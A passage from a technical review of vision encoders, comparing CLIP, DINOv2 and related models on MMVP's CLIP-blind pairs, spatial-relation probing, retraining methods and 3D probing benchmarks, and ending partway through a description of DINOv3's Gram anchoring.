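As the share of DINOv2 features rose to 75%, the model's MMVP score improved, but it got steadily worse at following instructions. Above 75%, both scores fell. A plausible reason is that CLIP's training has already brought its features closer to language, which makes them easier for the language model to use. When DINOv2 features dominate the mixture, the visual detail may be present, but the language model can no longer use it well.

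Adding the two vectors also mixes their information. The team's second version, *interleaving*, gives each encoder its own adapter and passes both sets of tokens to the language model, alternating between them in their original spatial order. This raised MMVP accuracy from 5.5% to 16.7%, while the instruction-following score went from 81.8 to 82.8. Interleaving doubles the number of visual tokens from 256 to 512, but the extra tokens don't explain the gain, because LLaVA with CLIP alone at a higher resolution used 576 tokens and reached only 6.0%.

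The gain was much smaller with the stronger LLaVA-1.5. Interleaving raised its accuracy from 24.7% to 28.0%, which is five more pairs answered correctly. At a higher resolution, accuracy reached 31.3%, but scores fell from 61.3 to 58.7 on TextVQA, a benchmark about text in pictures, and from 67.7 to 65.4 on MMBench, a general benchmark. The drop on TextVQA is unsurprising because CLIP's training strongly rewards attention to printed words.

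Testing DINOv2 features on pairs that DINOv2 helped to select is a little circular. Tong and colleagues also tried MAE, a self-supervised encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures and that had no role in the selection. LLaVA-1.5 with interleaved MAE features reached 27.3%, one pair fewer than with DINOv2. The circularity therefore probably doesn't account for the whole gain, although a difference of four pairs from the original model is weak evidence. DINOv2 features also helped the first LLaVA to tell the pictures apart more often, but every mixture stayed below the 25% expected from guessing.

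### How far the pairs generalise

The image pairs in MMVP were selected because the two encoders disagree on them, so the benchmark shows that disagreements exist but not how common they are. ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone form more than 800 billion pairs, so even a disagreement rate of one pair in a billion would yield several hundred examples, more than enough to fill the benchmark.

A low score on a pattern doesn't establish that CLIP is generally poor at it. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 did worst on the "text" pattern of the nine, getting one pair out of 15 right, yet CLIP recognised most of the nonsense strings that Materzyńska and colleagues showed it. These results are compatible because of how the pairs were selected. When a difference in printed text strongly affects CLIP's embeddings, the two embeddings tend to be too far apart to pass the 0.95 similarity test, so the remaining pairs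 are those in which the text made little difference to the embedding.

The rule also leaves out the reverse case, pairs of images that DINOv2 represents as similar and CLIP represents as different. Liu and colleagues later searched for this kind of pair using models trained on the same images. A benchmark of such pairs might make CLIP look better than DINOv2 at telling images apart.

The team could include a pair only if someone could put the difference between the images into a question with two clear answers. It is easy to ask which way a dog faces, but harder to ask about the grain of its fur or the way light falls across a room. GPT-4 then sorted the questions rather than the pictures, so the nine patterns are categories of questions that people thought to ask. Leaving out differences that are hard to describe could be a serious omission in a study of self-supervised encoders, because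 the features they learn without captions may be the hardest to describe.

Ranjan, Wen and Bhat (2024), in *Unveiling Glitches*, avoided the fixed thresholds but not this problem. They compared each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in CLIP and in DINOv2, using the captioned photographs of Flickr8k, and asked GPT-3.5 to name CLIP's faults from the captions. Some of the 14 faults it named, such as direction and colour, are also on the MMVP list, while others, such as seeing water where there is none, are not. The faults are best read as suggestions, because a caption rarely mentions everything in a photograph and the team treated DINOv2's ranking as more or less correct.

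Even for the dogs, a DINOv2 similarity below 0.6 could come from the background, the lighting or the breed, so the mining rule doesn't show that DINOv2 encodes the direction they face. A person chose to ask about direction, and DINOv2 can't answer the question because it has no text encoder. The experiments with mixed features suggest that DINOv2 adds some useful detail, but their overall scores don't show which patterns improved.

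Researchers also disagree about how meaningful the similarity between two pictures in CLIP is. CLIP's loss compares pictures only with captions, not with each other. Many pictures can have the same cosine with the caption "a cat" and still be far apart, so the distances between them might be arbitrary. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) argues against this because training ties each picture to many captions. The objection is geometrically sound, since in $d$ dimensions a vector is completely determined by its dot products with $d$ linearly independent vectors. The paper also re-examines a retrieval test with cats and dogs on which CLIP had done badly, and reports that DINO did even worse. Both points support using CLIP similarity in the mining rule, but they don't put 0.95 in CLIP and 0.6 in DINOv2 on the same scale.

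### Retraining CLIP to repair the failures

If CLIP's training does little to reward representing such details, further training with a different objective might add them, but the image encoder must still match the old text encoder. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un2CLIP*, did this further training with an image generator called unCLIP, which learns to produce a picture from its CLIP embedding and must fill in whatever the embedding leaves out. If the embedding doesn't specify which way the dog faces, the generated dog may face either way.

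Li and colleagues froze the generator and trained the encoder to make its job easier. The generator works by removing noise, so the loss is the error in its estimate of the noise:

$$\min_E \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\epsilon,t} \left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_G(x_t, t, E(x)) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture $x$ with an amount of noise set by $t$, $\epsilon$ is that noise, $\epsilon_G$ is the generator's estimate of it, and $E(x)$ is the embedding. The training uses about three million pictures and no captions. Keeping the generator fixed helps keep the new embeddings compatible with the text encoder. When Li and colleagues trained the generator as well, it reconstructed pictures slightly better, but the MMVP-VLM average was 27.4% instead of 32.6%.

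OpenAI's ViT-L/14 averaged 19.3% before the retraining, so the method gained 18 pairs out of 135. Two other methods that use image generators, DIVA and GenHancer, reached 25.9% and 31.9%. With un2CLIP's encoder, a version of LLaVA-1.5 improved on MMVP from 24.7% to 31.3%. But the score on orientation fell with un2CLIP from 13.3% to zero. That is a loss of only two pairs, but it means the method didn't repair the failure in the dog example. This is odd because Li and colleagues also show a reconstruction in which retraining corrected an object's orientation. The new embedding may sometimes contain the direction in a form that the comparison with text can't use.

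A higher MMVP-VLM score doesn't guarantee better performance on other visual tasks, either. Li and colleagues tested the retrained encoders on labelling every pixel of a picture. With the best of the four labelling procedures they tried, un2CLIP raised the average score from 30.8 to 34.3, while GenHancer lowered it to 21.1.

Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models*, used DINOv2 as the teacher instead of a generator. They did not ask CLIP to copy DINOv2's vectors. For each pair of training pictures, they compared the similarity in CLIP with the similarity in DINOv2 and penalised the difference:

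$$L = w\left(k_1(f(x_i), f(x_j)) - k_2(g(x_i), g(x_j))\right)^2 + \lVert f(x_i) - f_0(x_i) \rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the CLIP encoder during retraining, $f_0$ is the original and $g$ is DINOv2. The functions $k_1$ and $k_2$ measure similarity (in the main experiments, based on the cube of a dot product plus a constant), and $w$ sets the balance between the two terms. The full loss averages over the training pictures. The first term pushes the embeddings of CLIP-blind pairs apart, and the second keeps every picture close to its original embedding so that captions still match.

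Gong and colleagues retrained CLIP's ViT-L/14 on ImageNet in about 30 hours on two consumer graphics cards. Average accuracy on 11 recognition benchmarks, with the categories given as text, rose from 65.3% to 66.5%. In computer-generated scenes of simple objects, counting accuracy rose from 19.4% to 21.1% when CLIP compared the image with captions, and from 41.3% to 49.7% with a linear probe. Accuracy at judging distance rose 3 points with captions and 8 points with the probe. Most of what CLIP gained from DINOv2 therefore didn't carry over to comparing images with text.

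This method assumes that DINOv2's similarities are better than CLIP's. That is reasonable for counting objects, but the encoders sometimes disagree because they group images differently, not because one misses detail, and in those cases neither is wrong. The loss would still push CLIP towards DINOv2's grouping, and only the second term limits how far.

### The benchmark and the mining rule in 2026

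Researchers were still using MMVP in the summer of 2026. Both *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) and *ESC* (2026), which is about self-correction in vision-language models, count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. *ESC* also reports accuracy on single questions, which helps identify a model that gives both pictures the same answer, because it would score 50% on single questions and near zero on pairs.

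The MMVP scores given here are for models from 2023 to 2025 and do not show how well the best current models perform. GPT-4V's 38.7% is almost three years old. A high score from a newer model would also need careful interpretation, because the questions have been public since January 2024 and may have been in its training data.

The mining rule has meanwhile found a use in training. Yang, Yu and Wei (2026), in *Learning to Group and Order*, cut two pictures into squares, shuffle them together and train a multimodal model to sort the squares by picture and put them back in order. They choose difficult pairs with the score

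$$\text{sim}_{\text{CLIP}}(x, x') - \lambda\, \text{sim}_{\text{DINO}}(x, x')$$

which replaces the two thresholds with a ranking. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much DINOv2's opinion counts. The puzzles raised the model's average over 14 benchmark scores from 56.75 to 60.19 with random pairs. Following random pairs with pairs that are merely close in CLIP gave 60.43, and following them with CLIP-blind pairs gave 60.85. The puzzle itself therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the differences between the ways of choosing pairs are small enough to be chance. The CLIP-blind pairs also helped in a slightly unexpected place. They did better than random pairs on spatial questions, 62.3 against 59.8, but a little worse on fine visual detail, 74.5 against 74.9.

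## Whether the confused detail is missing from CLIP or only not read out

When CLIP gives two visibly different pictures almost the same embedding, either the image encoder lacks the detail that separates them or the comparison with captions doesn't read it out. A good test is to keep the encoder fixed and change the method used to read its output.

### The same encoder with a different reader

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP with three multimodal language models that use the same image encoder, a ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel input. The developers of these models left CLIP's weights frozen, so everything the language models receive from a picture comes from the patch tokens of the original CLIP encoder.

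The main test was What'sUp, a benchmark introduced by Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* They photographed pairs of household objects in controlled arrangements. In subset A, one object is to the left of, to the right of, on or under the other. Subset B replaces "on" and "under" with "in front of" and "behind". Every pair appears in all four arrangements, so knowing that cups are usually on tables doesn't help a model.

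Li, Koh and Du gave each model two photographs and their captions, and the model had to choose a caption for each photograph. One photograph might show a dog to the left of a table and the other a dog to the right. CLIP chose the caption with the higher cosine similarity to the photograph. The team asked the language models whether the photograph showed each caption, and took the caption with the higher probability of "Yes". The table gives pair accuracy, and guessing would give 25%.

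| Model | Left/right, A (%) | On/under, A (%) | Left/right, B (%) | Front/behind, B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.9 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 7.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.2 | 52.4 | 97.1 | 52.9 |
| Phi-3-V | 95.1 | 58.3 | 100 | 26.5 |
| LLaMA-3-V | 96.1 | 64.1 | 100 | 47.1 |

On left/right in subset A, CLIP chose the right caption for both photographs in 2 of 103 pairs, and LLaVA did so in 96. CLIP was right on 49.0% of the individual photographs, so it chose the same caption for both photographs in 97 pairs.

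For left and right, this is close to a proof that the detail is in CLIP's image encoder, because the language model gets no other information about the photograph and knowing which objects are present isn't enough to answer. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reports that language models can largely make up for image features that contain little context, so the language model may have to do some work to extract left and right from the patch tokens.

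The other two relations are less clear, partly because the scores depend on how the team asked. When LLaVA answered a direct question instead, its front/behind score rose from 52.9% to 97.1%. With the same change, LLaMA-3-V's on/under score fell from 64.1% to 20.4%. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence about the encoder than a low one.

On MMVP, the benchmark built from CLIP-blind pairs, Li, Koh and Du measured 14.0% for CLIP and 36.0% for LLaVA-1.5. Tong and colleagues had reported only 24.7% for LLaVA-1.5, but they had the model write its answers, so it failed a pair if it leaned towards one answer. Li, Koh and Du turned the questions into captions by hand and checked which of the two pictures got the higher probability of "Yes" for each caption. A general leaning towards "Yes" for a caption affects both pictures and largely cancels out, so a small difference in the right direction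 is enough. They also corrected some mislabelled images. The 36.0% is therefore comparable with the 14.0% but not with the original scores.

### Which difference matters

The language models differ from CLIP in their training data, the tokens they use and how they combine pictures with text. Li, Koh and Du changed these one at a time. The scores below are for left/right in subset A.

| Model | Pair accuracy (%) |
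|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.9 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on LLaVA's data | 1.9 |
| The same, with reversed captions as wrong answers | 1.0 |
| CLIP with patch tokens | 9.7 |
| CLIP with patch tokens and position encoding | 22.3 |
| The same, with a stronger text encoder | 10.7 |
| LLaVA retrained with patch tokens | 68.9 |
| LLaVA retrained with the class token only | 8.7 |
| LLaVA as a CLIP-like encoder, with the question | 95.1 |
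| LLaVA as a CLIP-like encoder, without the question | 0.0 |

Training data alone may not explain the gap. LLaVA's data includes about 14,000 captions and answers with phrases like "on the left", but fine-tuning CLIP on it with a frozen image encoder changed nothing. Unfreezing SigLIP's image encoder still left pair accuracy below 4%. These results are stronger evidence against fine-tuning as an easy fix than against data as a cause, because there weren't enough resources to train a model from scratch.

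LLaVA's accuracy depends heavily on which tokens it receives. Li, Koh and Du retrained it with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. This is why the version with patch tokens reaches 68.9% rather than 93.2%. With only the class token, accuracy fell to 8.7%. They conclude that the detailed information is in the patch tokens. That is clearly true, but the result doesn't establish that the class token lacks this information, since the language model may have failed to learn how to use a single vector.

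Giving CLIP the patch tokens helped much less. The team trained a small network on top of the frozen encoder and averaged its outputs into one image vector. Averaging ignores the order of the tokens, so the vector keeps an object's position only if the tokens themselves encode it. To supply that information, the team added a position encoding that rotates each token by an angle depending on its place in the sequence. This raised accuracy to 22.3%, still slightly below guessing. The result does show some signal, since the model now gave the two photographs different captions in 36 pairs and matched them correctly in 23 of those.

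For the last two rows of the table, the researchers turned LLaVA into an encoder that outputs one vector for a picture and one for a caption, and compared them by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. This worked very well when the model received the question along with the picture, but failed without it. On MMVP, removing the question lowered accuracy from 30.0% to 9.3%. Comparing two vectors therefore doesn't in itself prevent the model from telling left from right. Without the question, however, the model has to produce a single vector that suits any caption it might later be compared with, and left/right is a small part of what captions describe.

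### Left and right in the embedding itself

CLIP's embedding also has to suit any caption, but it may still contain left and right. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) trained linear probes on the embeddings of ten language-supervised encoders, using the left/right photographs from subset A. Depending on the encoder, the probes gave the correct direction for 65% to 94% of the test photographs, which showed pairs of objects that were absent from the training set.

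They improved on this with a mirror. If $z(I)$ is the embedding of a picture and $FI$ is the same picture flipped horizontally, the part of the embedding that flipping reverses is

$$z^-(I) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(I) - z(FI)\right)$$

Anything that is the same in both versions, such as what the objects are, cancels out. Probes on $z^-$ were right 77% to 99% of the time. But $z^-$ also uses the embedding of the flipped picture, so the lower range is the fairer measure of what can be read from one embedding.

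Comparing the same embeddings with captions didn't recover the direction. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested whether a caption such as "a mug to the left of a plate" matches the photograph better than its mirror image, correcting for a general tendency for unflipped photographs to score higher. Accuracy was between 47% and 51% for all ten encoders. They also searched a million captions for the pair that best separated left from right. On nine encoders, the best pair stayed near chance with new objects. On the tenth, a convolutional CLIP, it reached 68%.

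The reason is geometric. Let $m$ be the difference between the average embedding of the "left" photographs and that of the "right" ones, and let $d$ be the difference between the embeddings of the two captions. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the dot product $z(I) \cdot d$ among photographs of the same kind. If this variation is roughly normal, the captions choose correctly with probability

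$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{m \cdot d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $d$ is perpendicular to $m$, the fraction is zero and the accuracy is 50%, however large $m$ is. In every encoder, the direction that separated the captions was within five degrees of perpendicular to the direction that separated the photographs. The formula predicted actual left/right accuracy to within 1.6 percentage points on average. With the best possible $d$ it gives 93.5%, whereas real captions reached 50.2%.

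This also explains why a CLIP-blind pair doesn't prove that a concept is missing. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine of 0.95 are still 0.32 apart. If "left" and "right" photographs differ by that much in a consistent direction, and little else varies along it, a probe will separate them almost perfectly. A high cosine means that the difference is small compared with what the two pictures have in common, but a small difference can still be easy to find.

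However, the embedding doesn't always retain the direction. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou pasted two cut-out objects onto a plain background and moved them around each other in 90° steps. The embedding showed almost perfectly whether the objects were side by side or one above the other. But on nine of the ten encoders, no probe they trained did much better than chance at identifying which object was on which side. Probes on the patch tokens of the same pictures identified the correct one of the four arrangements 81% to 99% of the time.

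A likely reason for the difference is that only one object moves in the What'sUp photographs, so a probe can do well by detecting that something is on the left side of the frame. In the pasted pictures, the two objects swap places, so the embedding has to link each object to its position.

Ordinary, cluttered photographs look more like the second case. On COCO photographs, probes on the embedding scored 48% to 54%, while a formula that estimates the objects' positions from the patch tokens scored 72% to 75%. CLIP therefore encodes left and right, but the information is not read out, and where it is lost depends on the photograph. In simple photographs, it reaches the embedding, but matching the embedding to captions doesn't pick it up. Little of it reaches the embedding in more demanding photographs, although it is present in the patch tokens.

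### The caption's side of the comparison

The text encoder contributes to the failure too. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) found that changing one spatial word in a caption, for example "on" to "beneath", moved CLIP's representation of the whole caption less than changing a colour did. The cosine between the old and new representations was 0.992 for the spatial word and 0.943 for the colour.

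They then trained probes to identify which of 16 spatial words a caption contained. At the word's own position in the text encoder, the probe's accuracy was 93 percentage points above chance, almost the maximum. At the final token, which CLIP uses to represent the whole caption, it was 7 points above chance. A probe given only the number of times each word appeared in the caption was 37 points above chance, so the final token retained less about the spatial relation than the word counts did.

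These captions were unusually long, with up to five sentences about different objects. When Garg and Shani cut each caption down to the sentence they had edited, CLIP kept about half of the signal in the word count instead of a fifth. They also tested word order by swapping the two objects, as in "cat on mat" and "mat on cat". A probe distinguished the original from the swapped version 57% of the time, and some of that accuracy may come from one version being more plausible.

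Replacing the text encoder with a stronger one didn't help in Li, Koh and Du's experiment, so the text encoder isn't the only cause. Koishigarina and colleagues describe CLIP as treating a scene as an unordered collection of concepts when it compares a picture with text. For spatial relations, either the weak trace in the caption or the mismatch of directions is enough to produce that behaviour.

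### How a small CLIP-style model learns left from right

CLIP's training method can in principle produce a model that matches left and right correctly. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) showed this in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* by training a small image transformer and a small text transformer from scratch with CLIP's loss. Each picture is a row of ten cells, one or two of which contain an object, represented by a number. The captions have the form "17 is on the left of 19".

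The standard set-up uses 20 kinds of object. Fifteen appear together in training, and the other five appear only on their own. In the test, the model has to match the right caption to a picture of two objects from the second group. Accuracy rose with more kinds of object, but showing each pair in more arrangements made little difference. The model can presumably memorise each pair when there are few kinds of object, but has to learn something general about position when there are many.

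To see what that was, the team reduced the model to a single attention layer with four heads. In one head, the class token took most of its information from the object on the right, whatever it was, and in others, from the object on the left. The class token therefore receives information about the two objects through different heads, which is enough to distinguish "17 left of 19" from the reverse.

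The preference comes from the position vectors. As in other vision transformers, the input at each cell is the sum of a content vector $e$ and a position vector $p$. The score that sets how much attention the class token $c$ pays to cell $j$ is then, apart from some smaller terms,

$$(e_c + p_c)^\top W (e_j + p_j) = e_c^\top W e_j + e_c^\top W p_j + p_c^\top W e_j + p_c^\top W p_j$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix. In the head that favours the right, the second term increases steadily from left to right across the picture. It contains nothing about the object in cell $j$, which is why the head works for pairs it has never seen. When Yamamoto and colleagues set this term to zero in all heads, accuracy fell to about 50%. The model could still tell which two objects were in the picture but had to guess their order. The same pattern appeared in 4 × 4 pictures, where accuracy on new pairs reached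 98%.

The text encoder needed more capacity when the captions used both "left of" and "right of". The model learned to treat "17 is on the left of 19" and "19 is on the right of 17" as equivalent when the text encoder had two layers, but not when it had one.

This rules out that CLIP's loss or its single class token makes left and right unlearnable. But the toy data rewards the distinction far more than web captions do. Every two-object caption states the relation, and each object is on the left as often as on the right. With 15 kinds of object, ten pictures of each ordered pair and batches of 50, about one in five of the batches containing a given picture also contain its reversed caption, which would be very rare in CLIP's training.

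Training on captions about spatial relations may not be enough for real photographs. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch with varying shares of such captions, up to 100%, and the models still couldn't use captions to tell left from right in the What'sUp photographs. Objects in photographs cover many patches and vary in appearance, while each object in the toy pictures fills one cell. Yamamoto and colleagues leave open whether large models trained on natural images contain the same mechanism.

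### When the language model is the bottleneck

LLaVA solved 36.0% of MMVP's 150 pairs and missed the other 96. For those pairs, CLIP may lack the detail, or the language model may fail to use it. LLaMA-3-V, with the same encoder, solved 75 pairs, including at least 21 that LLaVA missed. Some of these will be lucky guesses, but probably not all. Li, Koh and Du also tried giving the image more weight when generating answers. This improved LLaVA-1.5 by 6%, about as much as adding DINOv2's tokens had, although it supplies no new visual information.

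*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of loss on a larger scale. The study used four image encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, each connected to the language model Vicuna. For each task, it compared the language model's answers with a direct readout from the frozen encoder. In the matching tasks, for example, one picture has a marked point and a second picture has four candidate points. The readout picks the candidate whose patch token has the highest cosine similarity to the marked point's token, which requires no training.

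| Task | DINOv2, readout (%) | DINOv2, language model (%) | CLIP, readout (%) | CLIP, language model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part on two objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 38.4 | 29.7 |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 29.5 | 17.1 |
| Match points in two views of a scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 53.2 | 18.1 |
| Say which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 85.2 | 62.3 |
| Match art styles | 67.5 | 53.0 | 76.1 | 53.8 |
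| Find the odd 3D object out | 59.8 | 31.5 | 50.3 | 32.8 |

The language models did worse than the readout on every task. Guessing gives 25% on the three point-matching tasks and 50% on depth and art style, so most of their scores were close to chance or below it. They also gave a similar mix of answers when Fu and colleagues replaced the picture with a blank one. DINOv2 had the best readout of the four encoders on five of the six tasks, but the language model attached to it was never the best, so judging the encoders by the language models' answers would have missed DINOv2's advantage.

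Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information is lost. For tasks where patch tokens can be read out without training, the readout mostly kept working on the image tokens throughout the language model's layers, though performance sometimes dropped sharply at the last one. Tuning the prompt helped only a little. They also fine-tuned the encoder, the connecting network and the language model separately, using 5,000 examples per task and the same number of trainable weights. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model improved results the most.

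The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, because the readout uses a method chosen for each task, while the language model has to understand the question and find the marked points. Five of the six tasks also require comparing several pictures, and on the sixth, depth, the language models stayed above chance. Still, the results make it hard to conclude from a wrong answer that the encoder lacks the detail. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports a starker case with simple drawings. Probes on the encoders of two small models answered questions about two circles and counted line crossings with at least 99.47% accuracy.

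Newer models have narrowed the gap mainly for things that have names. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) split a part-matching task into parts with a common name, such as a bicycle's pedal, and parts without one, such as the joint between two frame tubes. For named parts, Qwen3-VL-8B's best answers were 65.3% correct, close to the 68.6% from comparing its internal image tokens. For unnamed parts, the figures were 47.9% and 61.6%. The gap was larger for unnamed parts in five of the six models on this task. The exception, the smallest InternVL3.5, did poorly on both kinds.

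The contrast was clearer for random squiggles. Qwen3-VL-8B matched common shapes such as stars and circles almost perfectly, but its direct answers were right for only 57.1% of squiggles, compared with 86.1% for the internal comparison. Prompting it to reason step by step lowered its score to 37.7%, apparently because it generated descriptions that didn't fit. When Shahgir and colleagues taught models arbitrary names for the squiggles, performance improved substantially. Training directly on the matching task improved it further, without making the shapes easier to tell apart by name inside the model.

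## Depth, surfaces and object boundaries: the spatial detail in self-supervised encoders

Estimating how far away a wall is, which way a tabletop tilts or where a chair ends takes information about every point in the picture, while telling left from right takes only a rough idea of where things are. Researchers look for this detailed information mainly in the patch tokens, because each one corresponds to one place in the picture. Self-supervised encoders usually do better on these tasks than language-supervised ones. The size of the difference depends on the layer and the kind of probe, so a low score doesn't always mean that the encoder lacks the information.

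### How to test patch tokens for spatial detail

All of these tests keep the encoder frozen:

- *Depth*. A probe predicts the distance from the camera to every pixel. One common score is the share of pixels for which the prediction is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. For a wall 2 metres away, anything from 1.6 to 2.5 metres counts as correct.
- *Surface orientation*. A probe predicts the *surface normal*, the direction at right angles to the surface. A floor's normal points up and a wall's points into the room. The score is the share of pixels for which the predicted direction is off by less than some angle, often 11.25°.
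- *Segmentation*. A probe assigns each pixel to a category such as "chair" or "floor". For each category, the score divides the number of pixels on which the prediction and the truth agree by the number that either of them assigns to the category. The final score averages this over all categories.
- *Correspondence*. This test needs no probe. Researchers match patch tokens directly, as Fu and colleagues did, and check whether the most similar token in a second view of the scene shows the same physical point. *Semantic correspondence* is the looser version with two different objects, such as the left ears of two dogs.

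A trained probe can score fairly well with little help from the encoder. The bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows nearby floor, so a probe can learn to predict short distances there. Photographs of single objects in many poses have fewer such regularities. Correspondence tests avoid this problem, but an encoder can match two points by recognising a part without representing its shape. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) cautions that depth and matching across views are indirect tests and may not be the best ones for comparing families of models.

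### DINOv2 and CLIP in the 2024 comparison

Later work builds on a comparison by El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*. They reasoned that an encoder that represents three-dimensional structure should encode the visible surface and represent the same point similarly from different angles. They tested ten pretrained models, along with larger and convolutional versions of some.

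Their probe was a small convolutional network that read several of the encoder's layers. They chose it over a linear probe because they saw no reason for an encoder to store distance linearly or in a single layer. The table gives the share of pixels whose distance was predicted correctly, for photographs of rooms (the NYUv2 dataset) and of single objects (NAVI). For the objects, they rescaled the distances in each picture to run from 0 to 1.

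| Model | Training signal | Depth, rooms (%) | Depth, objects (%) | Orientation, rooms (%) | Orientation, objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 93.4 | 68.8 | 62.0 | 47.6 |
| DINO | Pictures alone | 80.4 | 56.6 | 49.1 | 39.6 |
| MAE | Pictures alone | 67.9 | 36.3 | 44.6 | 30.3 |
| DeiT III | Category labels | 86.9 | 59.7 | 39.6 | 26.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | Generating pictures from captions | 82.6 | 51.9 | 58.3 | 40.3 |
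| SigLIP | Matching captions | 63.8 | 36.5 | 30.7 | 21.5 |
| CLIP | Matching captions | 52.1 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 17.0 |

DINOv2's depth maps showed details such as a toy cow's ear. CLIP's depth maps were blurry and seemed to reflect little more than the rule that floors are close to the camera. CLIP's orientation maps looked roughly right for rooms but clearly wrong for objects, as one would expect if the probe relied mostly on regularities in the photographs.

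Every model became much less accurate when the camera moved far enough. On NAVI, DINOv2's last layer matched 90.6% of points correctly when the two views were less than 30° apart, but only 32.0% when they were 90° to 120° apart. CLIP's best layer fell from 42.3% to 10.7%. Rooms were harder: when two views of a room were more than 60° apart, the best model, MiDaS, which was trained to predict depth, matched only 14.3% of points.

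When Stable Diffusion matched points on chairs seen from very different angles, it confused legs with other legs and seat corners with other seat corners. It often matched the right-hand leg in one picture to the right-hand leg in the other, although the camera had moved and these were different legs. El Banani and colleagues conclude that the features combine the kind of part with its position in the frame. Scores for semantic correspondence also correlated more closely with the depth and orientation scores than with the scores for matching across views. Matching dogs' ears well is therefore weak evidence that an encoder represents a dog's shape.

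### Did the comparison understate CLIP?

CLIP's low scores surprised El Banani and colleagues, who looked for a cause. The training pictures seemed an unlikely cause, because a CLIP model trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, did about as badly as OpenAI's, while Stable Diffusion, also trained on LAION, did well. Changing the architecture made the largest difference. A convolutional CLIP reached 78.1% on depth in rooms, compared with 52.5% for the vision transformer trained on the same collection. Stronger random distortions of the training pictures raised the convolutional model's score to 82.1%. The team suspected the training objective but couldn't identify what about it was responsible.

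Later measurements suggest that CLIP's low scores partly reflect how the team tested it. El Banani and colleagues report a root-mean-square depth error of 0.94 metres on NYUv2 for the larger ViT-L/14 version. For the same model and dataset, *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.37 to 0.40 metres, depending on the layer. The cause of the difference is unclear, but a generally easier test can't explain it, because the two papers report nearly the same error for DINOv2's ViT-L (0.31 metres in the first and 0.30 to 0.31 in the second).

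Two other findings suggest that the 2024 figures are too low for CLIP's vision transformers. In that study, CLIP's ability to match points declined from the first quarter of the network onwards, whereas Bolya and colleagues found that the best layer for a similar task was the 17th of 24. Fu and colleagues also read out depth from CLIP nearly as accurately as from DINOv2. If the 2024 study did underestimate the vision transformers, that would also explain part of the convolutional CLIP's apparent advantage.

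DINOv2 still leads in the newer figures, but by less. *ImageNet3D* (2024) found a similar pattern with a different test, a linear probe that estimates an object's pose from the class token. DINOv2 did best, followed by MAE and DINO, but the gaps between models were much smaller than in an earlier study.

### DINOv3's scores in August 2025

The DINOv3 paper gives a broader comparison with newer language-supervised encoders. Siméoni and colleagues trained linear probes on last-layer patch tokens for segmentation (ADE20k) and depth (NYUv2), and tested correspondence without training. The models compared include SigLIP 2, a 2025 successor to SigLIP; Perception Encoder, a CLIP-style model from Meta whose "spatial" version was trained further for tasks like these; and Web-DINO, another attempt to train a very large DINO model.

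| Model | Parameters (billion) | Segmentation (score) | Depth error (m) | Same point on an object (%) | Same part on two objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 6.7 | 55.9 | 0.309 | 64.4 | 58.7 |
| DINOv2 | 1.1 | 49.5 | 0.372 | 60.1 | 56.1 |
| Web-DINO | 7 | 42.7 | 0.466 | 55.0 | 32.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 1.1 | 42.7 | 0.494 | 49.4 | 42.6 |
| Perception Encoder | 1.9 | 38.9 | 0.590 | 39.9 | 23.1 |
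| Perception Encoder, spatial | 1.9 | 49.3 | 0.362 | 53.8 | 49.6 |

DINOv3 is much larger than the two language-supervised models, but size can't explain the whole gap. DINOv2 also beats both of them on every test, and it is no larger than SigLIP 2. Training without captions doesn't guarantee good patch tokens. Web-DINO has about as many parameters as DINOv3, but it only ties with SigLIP 2 on segmentation and does worse at matching parts.

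Using a linear probe on the last layer probably favours the DINO models. Perception Encoder's depth error is 0.590 here, but Bolya and colleagues report 0.309 for its last layer and 0.249 for its best layer. The network seems to contain the depth information, but a linear probe can't extract much of it from the final patch tokens.

### How Gram anchoring keeps patch tokens local

Gram anchoring counters the loss of local detail in DINOv3's patch tokens during long training. Without it, segmentation performance peaked after about 200,000 training steps, and in the 7-billion-parameter model it later fell below its early level. Siméoni and colleagues traced the decline to changes in the similarities between tokens. Early in training, a patch token was similar mainly to tokens from the same object, but later it also became similar to tokens from unrelated parts of the picture. The patch tokens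 also became more similar to the class token.

The remedy works like this:

1. Train for a million steps with the usual losses on the class token and on masked patches.
2. Take a copy of the teacher network from early in training, for example from step 200,000, when its patch tokens were still local. This copy is the *Gram teacher*.
3. Give the student a large crop of a picture, and give the Gram teacher the same crop at twice the resolution. Shrink the Gram teacher's grid of outputs to the size of the student's.
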